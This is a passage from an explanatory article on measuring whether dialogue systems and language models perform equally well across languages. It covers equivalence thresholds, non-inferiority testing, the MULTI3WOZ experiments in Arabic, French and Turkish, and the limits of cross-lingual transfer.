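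The survey *Do you follow me?* describes a newer measure, relative slot accuracy, which ignores the unmentioned slots and so would remove the unearned credit for them. It would still be more lenient than joint goal accuracy because it gives credit for partly correct states. Researchers should therefore choose the measure that suits the service before they see the results. For bookings, that measure is joint goal accuracy, which gives a failing result here.

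Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, because a model can guess. Suppose a model scores 90 in English and 45 in another language, and each question has four options. The raw ratio is 0.50. Guessing alone would give 25, so a common correction subtracts that from both scores:

(45 − 25) / (90 − 25) = 20/65 ≈ 0.31

The corrected ratio is (T − c)/(S − c), where T is the target-language score, S is the English score and c is the score from guessing. If S is 90 and c is 25, a model that scored no better than guessing in the target language would have a raw ratio of 25/90, or 0.28, and a corrected ratio of 0.

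The correction can change a verdict near the threshold too. Scores of 90 and 86 pass with a raw ratio of 0.956 but fail with a corrected ratio of 0.938. The correction is rough because it assumes a model either knows the answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of being right, and some models choose particular option letters more often. Joint goal accuracy needs little correction, since a random guess would almost never get every detail right.

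### A weak reference

Relative equivalence is easy to reach when the full-data system is poor. In slot labelling, the large XLM-R model had an F1 of 45.2 when trained on all the Arabic dialogues, so the threshold for relative 0.95-equivalence is 42.9. A system trained on 20% of the dialogues met it with a score of 43.1. The English system scored 95.1, so this Arabic system reached 45% of the English score.

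This answer is correct but narrow. The other four-fifths of the dialogues made little difference to this model's performance, which is useful for planning a labelling budget, but that does not mean 20% of the data is enough for a good Arabic service.

The reference also depends on the model. When Hu and colleagues replaced XLM-R with a model pretrained only on Arabic, F1 rose to 54.9. With that score as the reference, the threshold would be 52.2, and even the XLM-R system trained on every Arabic dialogue would fall below it. Hu and colleagues call the full-data score an "upper bound", in quotation marks, and the term applies only loosely because the score is what one model achieved with one dataset.

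A larger dataset could also raise the full-data score used for comparison. The Arabic response generator's BLEU score was still rising slowly, from 17.4 with 80% of the dialogues to 17.9 with all of them. The ratio of those two scores is 0.97, but 17.4 might be a smaller fraction of the full-data score if someone collected twice as many dialogues.

Relative equivalence is also a weak measure of fairness between languages. An English tracker with a joint goal accuracy of 56.8 and an Arabic one with 45.5 both reach 0.95 of their own full-data scores, but Arabic speakers' requests fail more often.

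### Small tests and non-inferiority

Test scores are estimates, so a ratio slightly above 0.95 may be luck. Suppose an English system gets 450 of 500 questions right and a target-language system gets 430 right on 500 separate questions. The scores are 90% and 86%, and the ratio is 0.956. For separate questions, the usual approximation to the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is:

√[(1 − T)/(nT) + (1 − S)/(nS)]

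With T = 0.86, S = 0.90 and n = 500, this is about 0.023. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 0.91 to 1.00, so the target-language system could be as good as the English one or well below the threshold.

Finding no significant difference between the systems does not show that they are equivalent, because a small enough test can fail to detect almost any difference (Singh, 2026, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*). Singh looked at 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original, and found that none had a numerical tolerance stated in advance.

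Medical researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority tests. In an ordinary test, they assume that two treatments are equally good and look for evidence against that. In a non-inferiority test, as Schumi and Wittes explain, they start by assuming that the new treatment is unacceptably worse. They set a margin, the largest acceptable loss, then run the trial and calculate a confidence interval. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the whole 95% interval must lie above the margin. For a ratio, the margin is a number below 1.

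Absolute θ-equivalence is essentially this condition without the interval, so we can fix it by requiring the lower end of the interval, not just the measured ratio, to be above θ. The intervals below are for a target-language system's ratio to English. The interval from 0.91 to 1.00 comes from the 500-question example, and the others are invented.

| 95% interval | Non-inferior at 0.95? | Worse than English? |
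|---|---|---|
| 0.97 to 1.03 | Yes | Not shown |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.91 to 1.00 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.88 to 0.93 | No | Yes |

A system can be worse in one language and still count as non-inferior, because a real difference may be too small to matter by the chosen standard. Choi and colleagues found this for four models on three types of puzzle whose items were identical in English and Korean. Ordinary tests detected a difference between the languages, but it was at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

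The number of questions needed depends heavily on the true scores. If both systems were 90% accurate, about 660 separate questions per language would give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at 0.95. If both were 50% accurate, the same chance would require about 6,000. If the true scores were 90% and 86%, a ratio barely above the threshold, it would take about 31,000 questions per language just to bring the expected lower end of the interval up to 0.95.

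Parallel tests help because researchers can compare the systems question by question. Suppose the two systems in the example answered translations of the same 500 questions, and 30 were right only in English and 10 only in the target language. The interval for the ratio would narrow to about 0.93 to 0.98. The target-language system would then be clearly worse than the English one, but whether it meets the threshold would still be uncertain.

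How much pairing reduces the number of questions needed depends on how often the two systems disagree. For compressed models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Singh calculated that showing that two scores differ by less than two points takes about 2,164 paired questions, against 7,727 if the questions are treated as separate. Systems in two languages probably disagree on more questions than a model and its compressed copy, so pairing would reduce the number by less.

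These intervals cover only the choice of questions. Retraining a system from a different random starting point can also change its score, and Hu and colleagues trained each system only once. Their French state tracker had to reach 47.2 for relative 0.95-equivalence. It scored 47.8 with 70% of the dialogues, 46.4 with 80% and 48.8 with 90%, so it passed, failed and then passed again. Some of this variation is almost certainly noise. Hu and colleagues note that their main findings were consistent across languages and tasks, which makes the large gaps credible. But a result within a point or two of the threshold needs repeated runs.

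### Choosing a margin

Non-inferiority testing does not correct for an insensitive measure. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that detects differences poorly makes treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. The same can happen with language tests. If each test in the original example had 500 extra, very easy questions and both systems got all of them right, the scores would be 95% and 93%. The ratio would rise to 0.98 and the lower end of its interval to 0.957, so the target-language system would now pass without having improved.

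Researchers also need to justify the margin. The European Medicines Agency requires them to set it in advance. If they aim to show that a treatment works nearly as well as another, they must also explain what loss of effectiveness would be acceptable for patients. Axelsson says that no rule of thumb fits all trials. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of using a round number.

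Instead of choosing a round number such as 0.95 for θ, a business could start from the number of extra failures it would accept. The English detector scored 93.2, so if the business would tolerate two more misread messages per hundred in another language, the minimum score would be 91.2 and θ would be about 0.98. The Arabic and Turkish detectors, at 92.7 and 92.2, would still meet that minimum, but the French one would not.

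This still assumes that the score measures something users care about. Hu and colleagues warn against reading θ-equivalence as a proportion of capability. A system at 0.95 is not "95% as good" as the English one, just as a system with a BLEU score of 20 is not twice as good as one with a score of 10. They also acknowledge that automatic scores agree only moderately with people's judgements of dialogue systems. Accuracy counts every mistake by an intent detector as one error, but a mistake might only make the user repeat a sentence if the system asks for clarification, or lead to a wrong booking if it does not.

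## A controlled experiment with the same dialogues in four languages

In 2023 Hu and colleagues applied both thresholds to *MULTI3WOZ*. They fine-tuned small multilingual models separately in each language, using XLM-R for intents and slots and mT5 for state tracking and replies. Much larger models are now available, so the scores do not show how well a current chatbot would perform. The experiment is still useful because the training conversations were the same in each language, which makes the source of a gap easier to identify.

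### Writing the dialogues

*MULTI3WOZ* is based on MultiWOZ, a collection of English conversations about restaurants, hotels, taxis and other services in Cambridge. Hu and colleagues removed faulty dialogues, leaving 9,160 of the original 10,438. They didn't translate these into the other three languages, because translations tend to keep the wording of the original, which makes transfer from English look better than it is. Translated dialogues would also have kept the Cambridge setting, with Turkish users asking about restaurants there.

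The researchers moved the conversations from Cambridge to Dubai, Paris and Ankara. Native speakers compiled a database of places in each city, and the team paired each Cambridge entry with a local one that had the same price range and other fixed attributes, so a request for an expensive restaurant still had an answer. The Arabic version has no postcodes, and the researchers replaced some categories to suit local culture, such as nightclubs with water parks.

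Native speakers then wrote the dialogues from outlines. For each message, a writer saw a card in English that gave the message's purpose, such as searching for a restaurant, and the details to include, such as a booking time of 18:45. The writer wrote a natural sentence in Arabic, French or Turkish and marked the characters where each detail began and ended. The project involved 320 writers, took 14 months and cost about $64,500. Each language has 7,440 dialogues for training, 860 for validation (checking progress during training) and 860 for testing. A small group of the best writers reviewed all the validation and test dialogues.

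The outlines seem to have produced freer wording than translation does. Hu and colleagues used a language model to compare 1,586 Arabic dialogues with their English originals. The average similarity was 0.54, against 0.91 for the same dialogues in Multi2WOZ, a dataset of corrected machine translations. The new place names probably explain some of the difference.

### What equal data controls for

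The Arabic and English systems train on matching dialogues, so the Arabic system's lower score cannot be due to a shortage of labels. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute the gap that appears when systems train on all the data mainly to intrinsic bias, and they study adaptation bias by training on less of it.

The dialogues are not perfectly matched, because the Arabic, French and Turkish ones use a wider vocabulary than the English ones. The ratio of different words to total words is 0.010 in English, 0.023 in French, 0.032 in Arabic and 0.035 in Turkish. Grammar explains much of this, since a Turkish or Arabic word can take many forms. But the three non-English ratios are also 0.006 to 0.014 higher than in machine translations of the English dialogues into the same languages, so some of the variety comes from the writers and the local names. More varied text is probably harder to learn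 from, which could widen the performance gap even if the model treated every language equally.

### Scores with full training data

The table shows each system's score, with its ratio to the English score in brackets. The intent and slot systems use the large version of XLM-R, and the other two use the small version of mT5.

| Task and measure | English | Arabic | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
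| Intent detection, accuracy | 93.2 | 92.7 (0.99) | 89.2 (0.96) | 92.2 (0.99) |
| Slot labelling, F1 | 95.1 | 45.2 (0.48) | 78.0 (0.82) | 87.1 (0.92) |
| State tracking, joint goal accuracy | 59.8 | 47.9 (0.80) | 49.7 (0.83) | 52.9 (0.88) |
| Response generation, BLEU | 20.8 | 17.9 (0.86) | 13.9 (0.67) | 24.2 (1.16) |

All three languages reach absolute 0.95-equivalence on intent detection. On the harder tasks, the only pass is Turkish response generation.

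The state-tracking gap is the most reliable of these results. Hu and colleagues trained each system once, but the *MULTI3WOZ* paper gives averages over three runs of a similar tracker: 59.9 for English, 47.7 for Arabic, 49.8 for French and 53.6 for Turkish. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same dialogues with a differently designed tracker in *DIALIGHT*, a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems. That tracker scored 56.4 for English, 43.8 for Arabic, 47.0 for French and 48.9 for Turkish. The languages ranked in the same order, and the ratios to English were similar (0.78 for Arabic, 0.83 for French and 0.87 for Turkish).

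The results for response generation depend heavily on the model. With the large mT5, BLEU was slightly lower than with the small one in English and French, at 20.1 and 12.9. But it fell from 17.9 to 6.8 in Arabic and from 24.2 to 5.5 in Turkish, so the ratio of Turkish to English BLEU dropped from 1.16 to 0.27. This was probably not a single unlucky run, because Hu and colleagues saw a similar fall in the *DIALIGHT* experiments, where switching from the small to the large model roughly halved BLEU in Arabic and Turkish and hardly changed it in English or French.

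The cause may be the training settings rather than the larger model's knowledge of Turkish. Both studies used the same learning rate for the small and large versions. This rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and one that suits the small version may not suit the large one. A developer who checked the settings only in English would not have noticed a problem.

The English system can also fail. In *DIALIGHT*, the large English state tracker had a joint goal accuracy of only 18.6, while the Arabic, French and Turkish trackers scored 44.0, 46.8 and 48.5. Turkish would pass absolute equivalence with a ratio of 2.61, although the large Turkish tracker was no better than the small one. A ratio this far above 1 is a reason to check the English system before drawing conclusions about Turkish.

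Even when training goes well, BLEU is a poor way to rank languages. With the small model, Arabic scores higher than French on BLEU (17.9 against 13.9), but French scores far higher on ROUGE (40.9 against 15.0), which also measures overlap with a reference reply. The two languages are about equal on METEOR, a third such measure. BLEU is more useful for comparing systems in the same language, so the Turkish fall from 24.2 to 5.5 does indicate that the replies are much worse, or at least much less like the references.

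Scores for complete systems also vary between experiments. The success rate is the share of dialogues in which the system offers a suitable place and supplies all the information the user requested. In the *MULTI3WOZ* paper, Hu and colleagues reported rates of 39.0% for English, 36.7% for Arabic, 22.2% for French and 21.2% for Turkish. In *DIALIGHT*, the small model scored 46.0%, 42.6%, 41.5% and 48.0%, in the same order. The ratio of the Turkish rate to the English rate rose from 0.54 to 1.04 with the same dialogues but a different implementation.

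The success rates in *DIALIGHT* can be nearly equal despite the gap in state tracking because state tracking barely affects them. When the researchers replaced the small model's predicted states with the correct ones, the average success rate rose by less than one point. When they replaced its replies with human-written ones, it rose by more than 21 points. Bad replies can also raise the success rate. One model got inflated scores by putting every possible kind of detail into every reply.

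### How much of the Arabic gap was measurement

The largest gap was in slot labelling, where Arabic scored 49.9 points below English. Much of this gap arose because some Arabic slot values begin or end in the middle of a token. Arabic joins short words such as "in" and "and" to the front of the next word, so one token may contain both a preposition and the start of a hotel's name.

When Hu and colleagues moved the slot borders to the nearest token borders, F1 rose from 45.2 to 81.1, closing 72% of the gap with English. The *MULTI3WOZ* paper reports that the smaller XLM-R reached 78.4 in the same test. Switching to the Arabic-only model added 9.7 points, so moving the borders mattered more than the choice of model.

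Whether the 35.9 points were a measurement error depends on how the rest of the system uses the labels. If the label includes an extra letter, the hotel's name is slightly wrong, but a database search that allows small spelling differences, like the one in *DIALIGHT*, would probably still find the hotel. The user would then lose nothing, and the original score would exaggerate the harm. A search that requires an exact match would fail, and the user would have to repeat the request. A developer could avoid this problem by having the model write out the name instead of labelling tokens.

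A real gap probably remains after the correction. Arabic's corrected score of 81.1 is 0.85 times the English score, which still fails the threshold. It is higher than the French score of 78.0, but the researchers report the adjustment only for Arabic, so the two scores are not comparable. State tracking, where Arabic also had the lowest score, is better evidence of a gap because mT5 writes out each value and does not have to mark where it begins and ends.

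Errors in a test's reference answers can also make a gap look larger. Lee, Semnani and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks Underestimate the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents*, examined GPT-4's answers on X-RiSAWOZ, a dataset of conversations first written in Chinese. Its creators translated the test conversations into English by hand, then translated the English into French, Hindi, Korean and a mix of Hindi and English by machine, with human correction. Wrong reference answers made up 4.0% of the data in Chinese, 8.3% in English and between 12.8% and 19.7% in the other languages. GPT-4 therefore lost more marks for correct answers in the languages that had been translated twice.

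GPT-4's state-tracking accuracy, scored automatically, ranged from 55.6% in Hindi to 80.3% in Chinese, so the lowest score was 0.69 times the highest. Crediting correct answers that had been marked wrong because of errors in the reference changed the range to 77.8% to 88.6%, a ratio of 0.88. Lee and colleagues estimated that better rules for recording the state would narrow the range further, to between 89.6% and 96.8%. These corrections may be too generous, because the researchers reviewed only answers that disagreed with the reference and so would have missed wrong answers that matched a wrong reference.

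*MULTI3WOZ* should have less of this problem, since its labels came from shared outlines and native speakers reviewed the test dialogues. Its scores could still favour English because, as Hu and colleagues point out in *DIALIGHT*, the official MultiWOZ scoring script converts variants of an English value to a standard form but has no such rules for other languages. A Turkish system could lose marks for a harmless variation that the script accepts in English. *DIALIGHT* was intended to remove this bias, and the state-tracking gap was about as large there, so the script is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

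### How much data each task needs

Hu and colleagues also trained systems on random samples of the dialogues, ranging from 1% to 90%. The table, calculated from their scores, shows the smallest share at which a system reached relative 0.95-equivalence and stayed there at every larger share tested.

| Task | Arabic | English | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent detection | 3% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
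| Slot labelling | 20% | 2% | 20% | 6% |
| State tracking | 50% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Response generation | 80% | 40% | 70% | 70% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more data, and the table supports this. *MULTI3WOZ* cost about $2.35 per new dialogue. At that rate, the 223 training dialogues that an Arabic intent detector needs would cost roughly $500, the 3,720 for state tracking about $8,700, and the 5,952 for response generation about $14,000.

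English needs half as much data as Arabic for response generation. Hu and colleagues say that the other languages need more than 80% of the data, but in their detailed scores Arabic needs 80% and French and Turkish need 70%, still well above English. For state tracking, English needs 70% and Arabic 50%, but each language is measured against its own full-data score, and Arabic's was lower. With half the data, the English tracker scored 56.4, higher than the Arabic, French or Turkish trackers did with all of it.

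The gap between languages is also wider when data is scarce. The table below shows the ratio of each state tracker's performance to that of an English tracker trained on the same share of the dialogues.

| Share of dialogues | Arabic | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Intrinsic and adaptation bias are hard to separate completely because a shortage of labels reduces performance more in a language that the pretrained model handles badly. The model probably has more to learn from each dialogue in such a language. This matters for low-resource languages, which tend to be short of both pretraining text and labels.

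The Arabic figure for 5% is probably too low. Joint goal accuracy rose from 14.1 with 5% of the Arabic dialogues to 26.1 with 6%, and 74 extra dialogues should not make that much difference. English accuracy fell from 39.8 to 35.8 with the same increase in data. Single training runs on small samples are clearly noisy, but in all three languages the ratio is also lower with 10% of the data than with all of it.

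### Choosing which dialogues to write

A developer who has the English dialogues but can recreate only 5% of them (372) in a new language has to choose which ones. Hu and colleagues compared five ways of choosing, with scores averaged across Arabic, French and Turkish.

| Dialogues chosen | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 | Joint goal accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.9 | 65.2 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
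| For the widest variety of three-word sequences | 88.8 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| Equally from each domain, such as hotels or taxis | 87.2 | 65.3 | 21.1 | 10.1 |
| For a balanced number of uses of each slot | 87.9 | 65.0 | 26.2 | 11.3 |
| The longest | 88.3 | 66.4 | 26.7 | 11.5 |

Choosing the longest dialogues improved state tracking by 6 points, and choosing dialogues with varied wording gave the best results on the other three tasks. Both methods beat random choice on every average. Balancing the domains made little difference.

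However, some of the gain in state tracking comes from the unusually low Arabic score for random choice. Choosing the longest dialogues raised the Arabic score by 9.6 points, the French by 5.3 and the Turkish by 3.1. Random samples of 6% averaged 28.1 across the three languages, which is higher than the average for the longest 5%. Choosing for varied wording lowered the Turkish score from 27.3 to 22.8. With differences this unstable, a single run per method is not enough to show which is best.

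The advantage of long dialogues is probably not all noise, because they also did better in each language with a budget of 10% of the data, by an average of 4 points. With 50%, the advantage was only about 1 point. But the comparison is fair only if every dialogue costs the same. Long dialogues contain more messages to write and label, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them may increase costs. A developer who pays by the message might do as well with a larger number of ordinary dialogues.

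Savings on validation data look more certain. For intents, slots and replies, a system trained on a small share of the dialogues did almost as well with an equally small share of the validation set as with all of it. Hu and colleagues did not test this for state tracking because of the computing time required. They recommend spending money on training dialogues rather than on a larger validation set.

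They also trained one system on all four languages. Using different dialogues in each language gave slightly better results on intents and slots than repeating the same ones, but it did not improve replies. A team working on several languages at once may therefore not want parallel dialogues for training, because they add less variety to the data. They are still necessary for a fair comparison between languages.

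### One dataset and four languages

Joshi and colleagues placed English, Arabic and French in their highest resource class and Turkish in the next, so no language in the experiment is short of pretraining text. The gaps for Amharic or Yoruba are probably wider, but these results give no reliable way to estimate them.

The conversations are also tidier than real ones. Each writer composed both the user's and the assistant's messages, so the user never had to correct a misunderstanding or give up. The experiments used only text, so they leave out the speech recognition errors that occur with voice assistants, which may be more common in some languages than in others.

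The comparison between languages relies on automatic scores. Hu and colleagues asked ten people to try two of the *DIALIGHT* systems, but both systems were in English. It is therefore unclear how much worse users would find an Arabic booking service with a joint goal accuracy of 47.9 than an English one with 59.8.

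## Whether transfer from English closes the gap

In the four-language experiment, each system learned from thousands of labelled dialogues in its own language. Few languages have that many, so developers often try to reuse English dialogues through cross-lingual transfer. Perfect transfer would let a company offer its booking service in Amharic without paying anyone to write or label Amharic conversations. So far, transfer works well for some tasks and languages and hardly at all for others.

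### How transfer is meant to work

A multilingual model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation. Transfer relies on the model giving texts with the same meaning similar representations. Suppose developers fine-tune the model on English requests labelled with their intents, such as "Set an alarm for tomorrow at 7am". The Turkish request "Yarın sabah 7'ye alarm kur" means nearly the same. If its representation is close enough to the English one, the model will detect the right intent without any labelled Turkish requests.

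In zero-shot transfer, developers train a system on labelled English requests and use it in Turkish without training it on any labelled Turkish ones. If they can afford some labelled Turkish requests, they may add them to the English ones, which is mixed training. In translate-train, they use software to translate the English requests into Turkish and train on the translations. They can also keep the English system and translate at run time, turning the user's words into English and the reply back into Turkish.

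Zero-shot transfer fails if the model represents the two languages too differently. Translate-train can fail if the translations are bad or if a label ends up on the wrong words. In the Turkish request, for example, the time appears as "7'ye", but "ye" is a grammatical ending, not part of the time. Run-time translation needs no new training, but it adds two translations to every exchange, and either could change a name or a time.

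### Alarms, reminders and weather

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Multilingual Task Oriented Dialog*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2018) hoped that plentiful English data would make up for a shortage in other languages. They collected about 43,000 requests to a voice assistant in English, 8,600 in Spanish and 5,000 in Thai. The table gives the share of requests for which the best version of each method got the domain, the intent and every slot right.

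| Training data | Spanish | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10.6 | 20.8 |
| Machine-translated English only | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| In-language only | 74.8 | 84.8 |
| In-language and English | 76.0 | 86.1 |

Without training data in the target language, training on requests translated from English (translate-train) worked much better than zero-shot transfer. But training on about 3,600 Spanish or 2,200 Thai requests worked better than training on 30,500 translated ones, and adding the English requests raised the score by only a little over one point. The best Spanish system used a component pretrained on Spanish alone. Schuster and colleagues concluded that cross-lingual methods needed to improve.

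The Thai results also differed greatly between tasks. A system trained only on translated requests detected 95.9% of intents correctly, slightly more than the 95.1% for a basic system trained on real Thai requests, but its F1 on slots was 55.4, against 87.3.

### Booking dialogues in 2023

By 2023 developers had models pretrained on about a hundred languages, and Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on *MULTI3WOZ* with two of them. The scores below are for the large versions, listed in the order Arabic, French, Turkish.

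| Task and measure | Full in-language data | Zero-shot | Translate-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent detection, accuracy | 92.7 / 89.2 / 92.2 | 82.1 / 83.9 / 87.0 | 72.0 / 66.2 / 71.2 |
| Slot labelling, F1 | 45.2 / 78.0 / 87.1 | 29.2 / 59.8 / 71.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| State tracking, joint goal accuracy | 42.0 / 47.6 / 50.5 | 1.9 / 5.5 / 3.5 | 9.2 / 10.4 / 10.5 |

Zero-shot transfer, which uses no training dialogues in the target language, preserved most of the accuracy of intent detection. French and Turkish reached 0.94 of their full-data scores, just short of relative 0.95-equivalence, and Arabic reached 0.89. State tracking almost completely failed, with ratios between 0.05 and 0.12, and so did response generation, where BLEU never exceeded 0.5. The full-data figures for state tracking are a little low because the researchers had time to train the large model for only one pass through the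 data. With five passes, the small model did better on full data, but its zero-shot score in Arabic was only 1.5.

Training on a few dialogues in the target language can work better than transferring from thousands in English. Systems trained on a random 1% of the Arabic dialogues (74) scored 84.7 on intents, 35.3 on slots and 2.7 on state tracking. Zero-shot transfer from 7,440 English dialogues scored lower on all three. In French and Turkish, 74 dialogues were enough to beat zero-shot transfer on slots but not on intents. At the dataset's average cost, 74 dialogues would cost about $175.

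The translate-train results are harder to interpret, because they depend on the translated data. Hu and colleagues used GlobalWOZ, a dataset in which Google Translate had produced the sentences but the names of places stayed in English. A system was therefore trained on Arabic sentences about Cambridge restaurants and then tested on sentences about Dubai. The zeros for slot labelling come from labels in GlobalWOZ that mark the wrong stretch of text as the slot value. Translate-train can still be useful for slots, since Schuster and colleagues got an F1 of 72.9 with it in Spanish.

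In state tracking, translate-train worked much better with the small model, which scored 32.4 in Arabic and 32.9 in Turkish. A developer would have needed roughly 740 Arabic or 450 Turkish dialogues to do as well. The French score was only 9.8, which a developer could match with about 150 French dialogues. The low score is surprising because English-to-French machine translation is generally good, so the cause may be a fault in the data or an unlucky training run.

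Mixed training, which combines English and in-language dialogues in the same run, clearly helped when a system had less than 30% of the in-language dialogues. It made little or no difference to the amount of in-language data needed for relative 0.95-equivalence. English data can therefore replace some of the first dialogues a developer would collect, but not many of the later ones. This would help a company that wants a basic service quickly, but an Arabic state tracker would still need about half of the Arabic dialogues to get close to its full-data score. Mixed training also worked better than training on English first and the other language afterwards.

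### Why intents transfer better than details

To detect the intent of a Turkish request, a system chooses from a short list that is the same in every language, and it does not have to produce any Turkish. The request's representation can differ a lot from that of its English equivalent and still be closer to "set alarm" than to "check weather".

Slot labelling requires marking exactly where a value begins and ends, which depends on how the language builds words. State tracking is harder still for a system like mT5, which has to write the value out. After training only on English values such as "cheap" and the names of Cambridge hotels, it must write the Arabic name of a hotel in Dubai. An answer in English or with a misspelling is marked wrong, even if the system interpreted the request correctly.

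Joint goal accuracy makes the failure look worse because it counts a whole turn as wrong if one detail is wrong. The other scores suggest that transfer to French partly succeeded. The large French tracker had an F1 of 40.1 on slot values, although its joint goal accuracy was 5.5. F1 was 34.4 in Turkish and 17.0 in Arabic, which does not use the Latin alphabet. The small Arabic tracker did poorly even on F1, at 5.8, and its turn accuracy of 80.7 is about what a tracker that predicted nothing would probably get.

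### What large language models changed

By 2023, there was some evidence that larger models transfer better. When Hu and colleagues replaced the base version of XLM-R with the large one in zero-shot tests, accuracy on Arabic intents rose from 65.7 to 82.1 and F1 on Turkish slots rose from 56.2 to 71.2. With full in-language data, the same change added less than one point.

Lee and colleagues went further and did no training on dialogues. They gave GPT-4 instructions and about a dozen examples in the target language, and split state tracking into three steps. The model chose the domain, such as hotels, filled in that domain's slots, and matched each value to the list in the database. The best competing systems were trained on 134,000 machine-translated turns and 1,318 translated by people.

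GPT-4 had lower automatic scores than those systems in five of the six languages, with 66.5 against 73.1 in French and 55.6 against 75.2 in Hindi. But many of its apparent mistakes were correct answers marked wrong because of the label errors discussed earlier. Counting them as correct raised every score and narrowed the gap between languages. BLEU also understated the quality of its replies. In a manual check of 1,000 replies per language, only 4 to 8 contained a real error by the model.

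This is probably the best evidence that transfer and scale can replace most labelled dialogues, but the test was easier than a real conversation. At each turn the researchers gave GPT-4 the correct record of the conversation so far, so a mistake in one turn could not carry over into the next. The languages were Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Korean and a mixture of Hindi and English, all of which have plenty of text online. Lee and colleagues expect a significant drop in performance in truly low-resource languages, but knew of no dialogue dataset that could test this.

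Some language-specific work also remained. Matching values to the database raised the Hindi score from 34.8 to 55.6 but the French score only from 61.6 to 66.5, partly because people spell the same Hindi word in several ways. A developer who tested the system only in French might have left this step out.

### Facts that stay in one language

A model may fully understand a question in a language and still be unable to recall the answer in that language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ECLeKTic* with facts that are well known in only one language, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions from them, and translated each question into the other 11.

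The transfer score is the share of questions a model got right in the original language that it also got right in another. The best scores were 67.0% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, so about a third of these models' correct answers did not carry over. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The method also relies on the assumption that a fact missing from, say, the Hindi Wikipedia is rare in the rest of a model's Hindi training text.

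Facts carried over more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini's scores ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but also uses the Latin alphabet. Transfer could also be stronger in one direction. Facts from Hindi sources carried over to other languages 78.6% of the time, while facts from other languages carried over to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

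The problem seems to be mainly recall. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%, and when they supplied the relevant text, it reached 96.0%. The problem therefore matters less for booking systems, which get most of their facts from a database, than for a general chatbot that answers from memory.

Larger models did not solve the problem in this test. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points with a fivefold increase in size. The largest models answered more questions correctly in both languages, but mostly because they had learned more facts in the original language.

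### When languages compete inside a model

Training on English text along with another language can also slow the learning of the other language. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this in a study of 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They compared a model trained only on the target language with one that had an equal mixture of the target and a helper language. The score is:

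transfer = (2d − b) / d

Here d is the number of tokens the single-language model used, 42 billion, and b is the number the two-language model needed to predict the target language equally well. If b is 84 billion, the two-language model has trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language, the same as the single-language model, so the helper language made no difference and the score is 0. If b is 63 billion, the score is 0.5. If b is 105 billion, the score is −0.5, which means the languages interfered with each other.

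English was among the five best source languages for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13). But a source language can rank in the top five and still have a negative transfer score. The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. English is therefore a sensible default, but a related language with the same script may help more.

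Interference gets worse as developers add languages to a model of fixed size, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues describe it with this formula:

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

L is the model's prediction error in a language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, and the other letters are constants. The exponent 0.11 means each added language uses up some of the model's capacity. The exponent −0.04 means each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model learns something useful for it from the others.

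Both effects are mild. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language. Training it takes about 3.8 times as much computation. Four separate models would take four times as much as one, so sharing a model saves a useful amount of text but very little computation.

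This favours the view that scale can overcome interference, at least for languages with enough text. The formula assumes equal amounts of text in each language and ignores repetition. In practice, developers run out of text in smaller languages and have to repeat it, and in the same study each repetition helped less in Hindi and Swahili.

### Reasoning and medical questions

Training on English problems can leave a gap between languages even in mathematics, where the correct answer is the same in every language. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 English problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for correct answers and for answering in the user's language. The model averaged 54.2% on a test in eleven languages, but scored on average 27.5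 points lower in the other ten languages than in English.

Adding Russian translations of the same 1,000 problems raised the average to 57.9%, reduced the gap between English and the other languages to 22.6 points, and raised the average for low-resource languages from 29.5% to 36.3%. Some of this improvement came from having more examples, since training on 2,000 English problems gave an average of 55.8%. The rest suggests that training on the same problem in two languages helps a model transfer what it has learned to a third. Adding more languages brought smaller gains.

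These results show that training on English problems alone is a poor choice, because adding one well-resourced second language improved results for languages that had no training problems, such as Swahili and Telugu. They do not show that every language needs its own reasoning data.

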